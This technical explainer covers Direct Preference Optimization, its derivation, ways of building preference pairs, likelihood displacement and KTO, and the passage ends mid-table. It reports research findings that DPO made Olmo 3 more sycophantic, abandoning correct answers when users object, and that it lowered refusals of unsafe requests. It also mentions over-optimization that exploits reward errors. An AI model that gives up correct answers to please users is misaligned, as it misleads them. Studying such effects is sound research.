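# Limits of Direct Preference Optimization: paired data, reference model memory and the Bradley-Terry assumption

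## How DPO turns comparisons into a loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another AI model has labeled as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a model of human preferences and then trains the language model against it. DPO combines both steps in one supervised loss. The derivation of this loss requires paired data, a frozen reference model to measure changes against, and annotators whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry statistical model.

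### Demonstrations, comparisons and RLHF

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text. Then they usually train it on prompts paired with good responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. This stage teaches imitation, which has limits. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Good demonstrations are also hard to obtain, and people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

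*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) set out the two-stage procedure that later work on language models followed. In the first stage, labelers read four candidate continuations of a text and picked the best. In early trials, people had trouble giving consistent numerical grades, and comparisons turned out to be almost as useful. The researchers used these choices to fit a reward model, a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. In the second stage, they trained the policy, which is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses, to produce text that the reward model scores highly. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and two million sampled responses.

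In the second stage, a policy trained to maximize the reward model's score can drift into text where the score is meaningless, because the reward model learned from a limited range of text. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of the response to the original model's. The average of this log-ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The penalty kept the policy in the range where the reward model is valid and preserved some variety in the output. In the style tasks, labelers judged only style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

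With x for the prompt, y for the response, r for the reward, π for the policy and π_ref for the reference model, the objective is

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where the average E runs over prompts from the data and responses from the policy. The reference model is normally the product of supervised fine-tuning, and the policy starts as a copy of it. Text consists of discrete tokens, so one cannot simply differentiate this objective through the sampled response. Hence the reinforcement learning, which has to generate fresh text throughout training and, with PPO, to train a further network that estimates how well the policy is doing.

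### From choices to scores

Fitting a reward model to choices takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response one score, and the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [ exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂) ] = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.731, and a lead of 2 gives 0.881. Put the other way round, the score difference is the log-odds of the choice: the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus that probability.

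This formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. It also assumes that a single score per response can explain every choice, which fails if, for instance, annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Fitting the reward model is ordinary logistic classification. It minimizes the average of −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ) over the data, where y_c is the chosen response and y_r is the rejected one.

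### The derivation

RLHF now has a reward to maximize and a penalty to respect. DPO rests on the fact that this problem has an exact solution on paper. Fix one prompt and write out the KL term. The quantity to maximize is the average, over responses from π, of r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]. Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization, and moving the reward inside the logarithm leaves the average of

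log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) ] )

The denominator is the reference model's distribution, reweighted so that responses with a high reward count for more. Its values do not add up to 1 over all responses, so it is not yet a distribution. Dividing by its total repairs that:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The objective to minimize is now KL( π ‖ π_opt ) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the best policy for the reward r. The reference model enters the method here, through the KL penalty.

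A higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 0.1 and 0.2. With β = 0.1, the optimal probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, so the least likely response becomes the most likely. With β = 1, they are 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, close to the reference probabilities. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

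For real text nobody can compute π_opt this way, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues worked with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and continuations of 24 tokens, which already makes about 10^113 of them. Rafailov and colleagues got round the sum by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

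The first term is cheap: it takes the probability of one response under two models. The second is the impossible sum, but it depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt and it disappears:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log[ π_opt(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ] − β log[ π_opt(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ]

This cancellation is why DPO needs pairs. Comparing responses to two different prompts would leave β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂) in the loss, and rating a single response would leave β log Z(x). RLHF can use other kinds of data because its second stage needs only a function that scores responses. DPO can also use rankings of several responses to one prompt. Rafailov and colleagues derive that version from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings.

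The last step brings in the Bradley-Terry model, which supplies both the score difference and the logistic function around it. Because it asks only for a difference of rewards, the expression above fits straight into it. Replace the unknown π_opt by the policy in training, π_θ (θ stands for its adjustable parameters), and ask for the parameters under which the observed choices are most probable. The result is the DPO loss:

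L = −E[ log σ( β log[ π_θ(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ] − β log[ π_θ(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ] ) ]

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with β log( π_θ / π_ref ) in place of the reward. This quantity is called the implicit reward, which explains the subtitle of the 2023 paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the reference model gives every response a positive probability, any reward function can be put in this form by adding an amount that depends only on the prompt. Adding that amount changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. The proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution, but a network with a fixed number of parameters cannot represent every distribution.

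### One pair, worked through

This example uses a single pair partway through training, with β = 0.1. The log-probability of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so it is a large negative number.

| Response | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −50 | −52 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −60 | −55 | −5 | −0.5 |

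The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.7. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response is σ(0.7) = 0.668, and the loss is −log 0.668 = 0.403. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical, every pair has a margin of 0, a predicted probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693.

The loss does not depend on how probable the two responses are on their own. Suppose the policy's log-probabilities differ by 10 in favour of the chosen response, and the reference model's differ by 3 in the same direction. Only the remaining 7 counts, and it is multiplied by β. Predicting a preference of 0.9 takes a margin of about 2.2, so with β = 0.1 the 7 would have to grow to about 22. With β = 0.5, 4.4 would be enough. When β is high, a small departure from the reference model is therefore enough to account for the labels, and the gradient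 that pushes the policy further shrinks early.

The gradient of the loss gives the direction of the next update:

∇L = −β · E[ σ( r̂(x, y_r) − r̂(x, y_c) ) · ( ∇ log π_θ(y_c|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_r|x) ) ]

with r̂ for the implicit reward. Training steps go against the gradient, so they push the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor in front sets how hard. For the pair above it is σ(−0.7) = 0.332, down from 0.5 at the start of training. Had the policy ranked the two responses the wrong way round by the same margin, the factor would be 0.668 and the push twice as strong. The reference model affects only this factor. It is frozen and contributes no gradient of its own.

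Rafailov and colleagues stress the weighting because cruder methods lack it. One baseline, unlikelihood training, only raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. On summarization, a model trained this way produced strings of the word "when".

The weighting does not guarantee that the chosen response becomes more probable. If the policy's log-probabilities in the example were −54 and −64, they would be 2 and 9 lower than under the reference model, and the loss would still be 0.403. In *Lecture 6*, part of a course on RLHF, Lambert points to a training run on a one-billion-parameter model in which the margin widened while the log-probability of the chosen responses drifted down. A falling loss therefore shows that the policy separates the pairs better, but is no evidence that the policy has become more likely to write the answers that annotators liked.

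### What the 2023 paper tested

Rafailov and colleagues ran DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and a default β of 0.1.

The first task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. In place of annotators, a sentiment classifier always chose the response it scored as more positive. Since the true reward was known, the researchers could plot each policy's reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. Over 22 training runs, DPO obtained the most reward at every level of divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that optimized the classifier's score directly. This is good evidence that DPO optimizes well. We can infer little from it about human data, because a classifier that gives each text one fixed score never produces contradictory preferences.

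The DPO experiments on summarizing Reddit posts used existing human comparisons and the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. On news articles, a kind of text outside the training data, DPO's win rate against the reference summaries was 36% and PPO's was 26%.

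The third task, single-turn dialogue, used a dataset of 170,000 conversations from the AI company Anthropic and a model with 2.8 billion parameters. DPO improved on the chosen responses in the test data and roughly matched a method that needs far more computation because it samples 128 answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The comparison with RLHF is weakest on this task because the only PPO model available was a public one that the researchers could not get to outperform the untuned base model. They also lacked the model that had written the responses, which would have been the natural reference model, so they made a substitute by fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

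"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" lists limits that are mostly about scope. It calls for fuller tests of how DPO generalizes to unfamiliar inputs, and of whether DPO can learn from unlabelled prompts by labelling its own outputs. It also notes that a slight decline late in the dialogue training may have been over-optimization, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward it has learned. DPO had not been tested on models much larger than 6 billion parameters, and GPT-4's verdicts changed with the wording of its instructions. The paper does not list the need for pairs, the reference model or the Bradley-Terry assumption among these limits.

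### Where DPO is used now

In 2026 DPO is one of several stages in the training of open models, some of them more than ten times the size of those in the original experiments. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, placed it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with 200,000 pairs for their reasoning models. *Thomson* (2026) describes two rounds of DPO before reinforcement learning, as a way to get the policy started with much less compute. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, put DPO after reinforcement learning. They trained their 70-billion-parameter model with DPO on a fixed dataset, then with an online version that samples new responses from the current policy and has another model judge them. The model's average on their development benchmarks rose from 55.3% to 61.2%.

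Reported β values are not always directly comparable. Xu and colleagues used β = 25 in the fixed-dataset stage and 0.1 in the online one, and *Limite 1B* (2026) gives β = 5 for a small model. The values of 25 and 5 belong to a variant that averages the log-ratio over the tokens of a response instead of summing it. For two responses of 250 tokens each, β = 25 with averaging is equivalent to β = 0.1 with summing.

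Lambert says DPO leads to "a good/solid model, but not to the best model", and that most large laboratories have the engineers to run something with a higher ceiling. In his textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, he puts DPO only slightly behind reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons and says the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data. Commercial access to DPO is also shrinking because OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Direct preference optimization* still explains how to submit prompts with response pairs, but eligible existing customers can create training jobs only until January 6, 2027.

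## Building the chosen and rejected responses

Most of the feedback organizations already have is not paired. DPO needs two responses to the same prompt and a judgment of which is better, because the term β log Z(x) cancels only between responses to the same prompt. Hugging Face's widely used open implementation therefore requires a chosen and a rejected completion in every training example, according to its *DPO Trainer* documentation.

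DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. A log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks usually holds only one response per prompt, although other methods can train on responses rated one at a time. An expert's demonstration has no rejected response to pair with it. Star ratings can be turned into pairs only when the responses answer the same prompt, so DPO cannot pair a five-star recipe with a two-star legal summary.

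### Four ways to obtain pairs

| Method | Responses per pair | Labels per pair | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | 2 | 1 human choice | How much better the chosen response is, and why |
| Scoring several samples | Often 4 or more | 1 score per response | The unused responses and the size of the score gap |
| Verifier | Enough to get a correct and an incorrect one | 1 automatic check per response | Prompts where all samples pass or all fail; differences among correct answers |
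| Strong model against weak model | 2 | None | Which response is better in this particular case |

Companies employ full-time annotators to compare responses, which is expensive. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) studies a cheaper source: chatbot users, whom ChatGPT occasionally shows two responses and asks to pick one. Users know their own questions well, but they may not read both answers. Cai and Li therefore generate the two responses with different models, one better on average than the other. Suppose attentive users prefer the better model's answer 70% of the time, while users who click at random pick it 50% of the time. On a scale from 0 (random) to 1 (attentive), a user who picks it 54% of the time scores 0.2. The company can then drop the labels of users with low scores. The score ignores the text of the prompts and responses, so the company would also drop careful users who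 prefer the weaker model's answers.

Other datasets use a language model as the judge. UltraFeedback, which Cui and colleagues released in 2023, has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. The responses came from a pool of models, and GPT-4 scored every one. DPO cannot use four scores directly, so a team at Hugging Face "binarized" the data. They kept the response with the highest overall score as chosen and drew the rejected one at random from the other three. Four responses allow six comparisons, and this procedure keeps one of them. It also discards the scores, so a pair with scores of 8 and 7.5 counts the same in the DPO loss as a pair with 9 and 2.

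In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate that using GPT-4o to score the preference data for Tülu 3, an open model whose developers started from 271,000 prompts, cost about $10,000. Ettinger and colleagues note that judges are also biased toward longer responses.

Answers to some tasks can be checked automatically. For the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues compared math answers with a reference answer and ran code against test cases. To build pairs with the same verifiers, one can sample several answers to each problem, then take one that passes as chosen and one that fails as rejected. If each answer passes with probability p, then n independent samples include both kinds with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight samples, this probability is 99% for a problem that the model solves half the time, but only 8% for one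 that it solves 1% of the time, so the hardest problems yield few pairs. If a verifier checks only the final answer, the chosen responses can also include faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right result.

The method that needs the least computation pairs a response from a strong model with one from a weaker model, usually of the same family. It always labels the strong model's response as chosen, without judging individual responses. In a test by Geng and colleagues, GPT-4o's judgments matched these labels for 80.5% of pairs. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, generating the data took about 6% of the computation needed for Tülu 3's data.

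### How much the quality gap matters

Geng and colleagues propose that the difference in quality between two paired responses, which they call the delta, can improve a model that already writes better responses than either. As a first test, they removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining chosen responses lowered the average benchmark score of the larger Llama 3.1 8B from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same responses, paired with even worse ones, raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

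In a toy experiment, DPO pairs taught Llama 3.2 3B whether to write more or fewer bold headings, but didn't indicate how many was right. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings beat one with two raised it to 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. Reversing the labels brought the average down to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at about 6.

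The method also worked at a realistic scale. After supervised fine-tuning, Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Training it on pairs from two small Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, raised the average to 63.4. Training it on Tülu 3's own judged data, which was made with much stronger models, raised it to 63.0.

They then trained on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. The results improved as the difference in judged quality grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with either the 32-billion or the 14-billion one made the model being trained worse than it was before DPO. In both cases, even the rejected responses were much better than what that model could write, and training lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses.

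Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses. When they kept the chosen responses fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, performance hardly changed. Better chosen responses consistently helped, even when the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses stayed the same. Geng and colleagues agree that very weak chosen responses limit the gain, but in their experiments, once the chosen responses were as good as the trained model's own, improving them further added little.

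Pan and colleagues support their view with a formula for the policy that minimizes the DPO loss:

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ [ π_c(y|x) / π_r(y|x) ]^(1/β) · π_ref(y|x)

where π_c and π_r are the distributions from which the chosen and rejected responses come. The formula assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent draws and that the policy can be any distribution. It does not need the Bradley-Terry model. To see why it holds, take all pairs that consist of responses a and b. The log-odds that a is the chosen one are log[π_c(a)/π_r(a)] − log[π_c(b)/π_r(b)], and DPO matches these log-odds with a difference of implicit rewards.

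DPO can exaggerate differences between the chosen and rejected responses because the formula contains the ratio of their probabilities. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, interpret the formula to mean that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. Suppose that responses differ only in whether they contain a bulleted list, and that 60% of chosen responses, 40% of rejected ones and 50% of the reference model's responses have one. With β = 1, the optimal policy writes lists 69% of the time, more often than the chosen responses do. With β = 0.1, it writes them more than 99.9% of the time. Training normally stops well short of this optimum, but the 81 headings are the same kind of exaggeration.

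Ettinger and colleagues relied on the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses for Olmo 3. For the reasoning models, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered a development model's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The gains were mostly in math, code and reasoning, but the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

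The models without extended reasoning were also trained on judged pairs. The team's first attempt, with a newer judge and newer models writing the responses, did worse than the data from the previous Olmo generation. They suspected that nearly all the responses were now good, which left little contrast. So they included responses from weaker models in every set and used the worst response as the rejected one. They describe these changes as critical. More data did not always help, and adding more coding prompts even lowered the coding scores. The team tuned the number of pairs as they would a learning rate.

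Pairs that work well for one model may need a different training setup for another. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO to train a mixture-of-experts model on Olmo 3's reasoning pairs. Such a model sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. The first DPO run made the model less accurate. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly over the subnetworks, DPO improved response quality while preserving reasoning.

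### What a fixed pair of models teaches by accident

If a strong model writes every chosen response and a weak model writes every rejected one, then π_c and π_r in the formula above are those two models. DPO moves the policy toward every trait that distinguishes the strong model from the weak one, including habits that nobody meant to teach.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a superficial feature predicts the label. If the feature appears in a fraction p_c of the strong model's responses and p_r of the weak model's, then guessing from the feature alone is right with probability 1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2. If the strong model uses bulleted lists in 80% of its responses and the weak model in 30%, this probability is 75%. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not reduce it. Using a varied pool of models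 can, because the model that uses lists more often sometimes writes the rejected response.

To test this, the researchers took the prompts from an existing dataset, which contained judged responses from many models, and built new datasets by generating responses with a single pair of models for each. They trained a small OLMo 2 model on each dataset. The original dataset's developers had designed it for this model. The original data raised the model's average score of 38.75% by 4.80 percentage points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average.

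In some of these datasets, length was an obvious clue to which response was chosen. Qwen3 4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3 0.6B, while the chosen response was longer in only 55% of the original pairs. Pairs from two OLMo 2 models had almost no length difference and still gave poor results. In one such dataset, a simple classifier that used only formatting features of answers to math problems ranked a chosen response above a rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair of models, it did so 100% of the time.

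Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average for three of four trained models, but the results stayed well below those from judged data. Curci and colleagues did not remove the formatting differences and retrain, so they have only indirect evidence that these differences caused the poor results. Their findings also conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, whose single-pair data worked as well as judged data on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A developer who wants to save the cost of a judge should therefore first compare the two kinds of data on the model they plan to train.

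Benchmarks can also miss behavior that a model learns from its data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model that has answered a factual question correctly switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after.

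The researchers traced most of the increase to the half of the data that came from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. A model trained on this half alone gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

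Inspecting the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the examples were multi-turn conversations, and the researchers found none in which the assistant wrongly gave in. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had little effect. Judged pairs from many models raised the rate much less, so the practical defense is to vary the models that write the responses and test the finished model for the strong model's known traits. Length is easier to control. Ettinger and colleagues kept only chat pairs whose responses differed by at most 100 tokens.

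### Pairs from the model's own responses

On-policy data avoids the problem of chosen and rejected responses coming from different sources, because the model being trained generates both. The comparisons therefore cover answers the model actually gives. But these responses go out of date as the model changes, so each new round needs fresh samples and labels, whereas off-policy pairs can be reused to train many models.

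Neither on-policy nor off-policy data is better in every case. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a mismatch between the data and the model hurt DPO more than PPO, and other work in which heavy use of on-policy data made training unstable. Geng and colleagues got a small gain from a mixed design. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses to those of the 3-billion-parameter version, and its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Supervised fine-tuning on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7.

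On-policy sampling can also turn demonstrations into pairs, with the expert's answer as chosen and a fresh sample from the policy as rejected. Pan and colleagues show that training on these pairs is essentially supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations. The gradient of the DPO loss suggests why. The gradient of log π_θ averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so when all pairs have about the same weight, the terms from the rejected responses cancel out and only the push toward the demonstrations remains.

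When labels are the main expense, it can help to sample more responses than will be labeled. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) started with a model that had already gone through one round of DPO. They sampled eight responses to each prompt, calculated the implicit reward margin for each of the 28 possible pairs, and requested a label for only one pair per prompt. Choosing the pair with the smallest margin, where the model was least certain, gave better results than choosing at random, and choosing the largest margin gave the worst. Over several rounds, the smallest-margin rule kept producing gains, while random selection produced few or none. Results were also better when more of the labeling budget was used in the early rounds.

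This is consistent with the finding that large quality gaps help. A small margin means that the current model scores the two responses similarly, but an annotator may still see a clear difference between them. However, these experiments used a reward model instead of human annotators. People would probably give less consistent labels if they had to judge many pairs of similar quality.

### Why the chosen response can lose probability

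Two samples from the same model are often alike, and training on similar responses can make the chosen one less probable. The first section showed that this can happen without any rise in the loss. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls during training along with the loss. Because probabilities add up to 1, the probability that the chosen response loses must go to other responses.

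The loss permits this because it depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. To see what a training step does, let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response. A step on this pair moves the parameters in the direction g_c − g_r. For a small step, and up to a positive factor, the effects are

change in log π_θ(y_c|x) = g_c · (g_c − g_r) = |g_c|² − g_c · g_r

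change in the gap between the two log-probabilities = |g_c − g_r|²

The second quantity is never negative, so the margin grows. The first is negative whenever g_c · g_r exceeds |g_c|². For example, with g_c = (1, 0) and g_r = (1.5, 1), the chosen response changes by −0.5 and the rejected one by −1.75, so the margin grows by 1.25. For unrelated responses, g_c · g_r is near zero and the chosen response gains probability. Similar responses depend on the parameters in similar ways, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other.

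Razin and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a single prompt, which asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and one-token responses. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so subtracting one token's vector from the other's removes most of what they share, and the remaining direction can favor an unrelated or opposite word. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

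This result also shows a limit of the theory by Pan and colleagues. One of their theorems states that a response outside the distribution that produced the pairs keeps its probability during training. But in a real network all responses share parameters, and "Yes" gained probability even though it was not in the data.

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse more unsafe requests, but DPO made it refuse fewer. They sampled two responses to each request from the model itself and labeled refusals as better than compliant answers, using a reward model to break ties. The model already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. After DPO, its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the rate for the smaller Gemma 2B fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models also refused less often on new prompts.

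To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues developed the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = S_c · S_r − |S_c|²

S_c and S_r are sums of the model's internal vectors at each token of the two responses. The CHES score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts a loss of probability. Computing it takes one pass over the data and no training. On subsets of UltraFeedback, ranking by CHES matched the amount of displacement. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, so searching for nearly identical wording is a poor substitute.

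### Preventing and detecting displacement

Filtering the data worked best in the refusal experiment. Refusal rates rose when the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that the rates fell again. Because the filter discards at least 85% of the pairs, avoiding similar pairs from the start may waste less data. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have the highest scores, and training on more varied responses with human labels caused no displacement.

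One can also change the loss. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response is less probable than under the reference model. With Δ_c and Δ_r for the changes in log-probability relative to the reference model, the loss is

L = −E[ log σ( β · ( Δ_c − Δ_r − λ · max(0, −Δ_c) ) ) ]

In the first section's example, the chosen response lost probability, with Δ_c = −2, Δ_r = −9 and β = 0.1. With λ = 5, the penalty changes the margin from 0.7 to 0.1 · (−2 + 9 − 10) = −0.3, and the loss rises from 0.403 to 0.854. The easiest way to reduce the loss is now to make the chosen response more probable, and the penalty disappears once Δ_c is positive.

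A simpler remedy is to add a supervised loss on the chosen responses, −α log π_θ(y_c|x), where α sets its weight. This term always pushes the probability of the chosen response up. In the refusal experiment it prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates further. Hugging Face supports combining the two losses, with a weight for each. The supervised loss is poorly suited to delta learning, however. When the chosen responses are worse than the model's own, as in the experiments by Geng and colleagues, imitating them lowers performance, and a large α would bring that harm back.

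Most training software records the numbers needed to spot displacement. In Hugging Face's trainer, `logps/chosen` is the average log-probability of the chosen responses, `rewards/chosen` is their average implicit reward, and `rewards/margins` is the average margin. The warning sign is a rising `rewards/margins` together with a falling `logps/chosen` and a negative `rewards/chosen`. The share of pairs that the policy ranks correctly, `rewards/accuracies`, can't be used to detect displacement because it can keep rising while displacement occurs.

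These metrics do not show which responses gained the lost probability. The change is often harmless, since DPO has improved many models despite it. To find out, one has to sample responses before and after training and count instances of the behavior that matters, such as refusals of unsafe requests.

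## Training on responses rated one at a time

Chatbot operators mostly collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on single responses, so there is no second response to cancel the term β log Z(x). In the first section's three-response example, with β = 0.1 and rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, this term equals 0.103. The optimal policy therefore gives the responses implicit rewards of −0.103, −0.003 and 0.097. The differences between them are correct, but each is 0.103 below the true reward. If users like the middle response, a loss that pushes the implicit reward of every liked response above zero will push this one past its optimum of −0.003.

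Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) deals with this by comparing each response with an estimated average. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) uses one threshold for the whole dataset, and Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) changes the scale of the rewards so that Z(x) is known in advance. All three keep the reference model.

### KTO's value function and baseline

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) starts from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and they are less sensitive to changes farther from that point. They also weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, by a factor of 2.25 for the median participant in experiments with monetary gambles.

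KTO applies the idea to changes in log-probability. Write Δ for log[ π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] and z₀ for the reference point. The value of a response is

v = λ_D · σ( β(Δ − z₀) ) if it is desirable

v = λ_U · σ( β(z₀ − Δ) ) if it is undesirable

and the loss is λ_D − v or λ_U − v, averaged over the data. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of label counts. Kahneman and Tversky's own function raises gains and losses to a power, which made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the logistic function. Not much of the psychology survives. Both weights are 1 by default, which removes the loss aversion, and the researchers concede that people almost certainly value text differently from gambles.

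The reference point z₀ replaces the missing partner. In DPO, the change in the rejected response's log-probability is the baseline for the chosen one. KTO uses KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref ), the average of Δ over the policy's own responses to the prompt. A little algebra shows why this is a sensible choice. At the optimal policy, βΔ equals r(x, y) − β log Z(x), and averaging over the policy's responses gives βz₀ = E[r] − β log Z(x). Subtracting one from the other leaves

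β(Δ − z₀) = r(x, y) − E[r]

so an exact baseline would cancel Z(x) after all, with the policy's average response as the partner. A desirable label then has to mean "better than what the policy now writes for this prompt". That bar rises as the policy improves, while a click recorded last month stays as it was.

KTO estimates the baseline because computing it exactly would require sampling from the policy, which is slow. It pairs each response already in the batch with the wrong prompt, so an answer about cake might follow a question about tax. The average Δ of these mismatched pairs is z₀ for the whole batch, with negative averages set to 0. For example, four mismatched values of 0.6, −0.4, 1.1 and −0.1 give z₀ = 0.3. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this estimate biased but convenient. It requires an extra forward pass and at least two examples per batch. Because all prompts in the batch share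 z₀, the cancellation above no longer holds prompt by prompt.

### One desirable and one undesirable response

This example uses the log-probabilities from the first section's DPO example, but the two responses now answer different prompts. One has a thumbs-up and the other a thumbs-down. Let β = 0.1, z₀ = 1 and both weights be 1.

| Label | Δ | Input to σ | Value | Loss | Update factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
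| Desirable | +2 | 0.1 · (2 − 1) = 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.249 |
| Undesirable | −5 | 0.1 · (1 + 5) = 0.6 | 0.646 | 0.354 | 0.229 |

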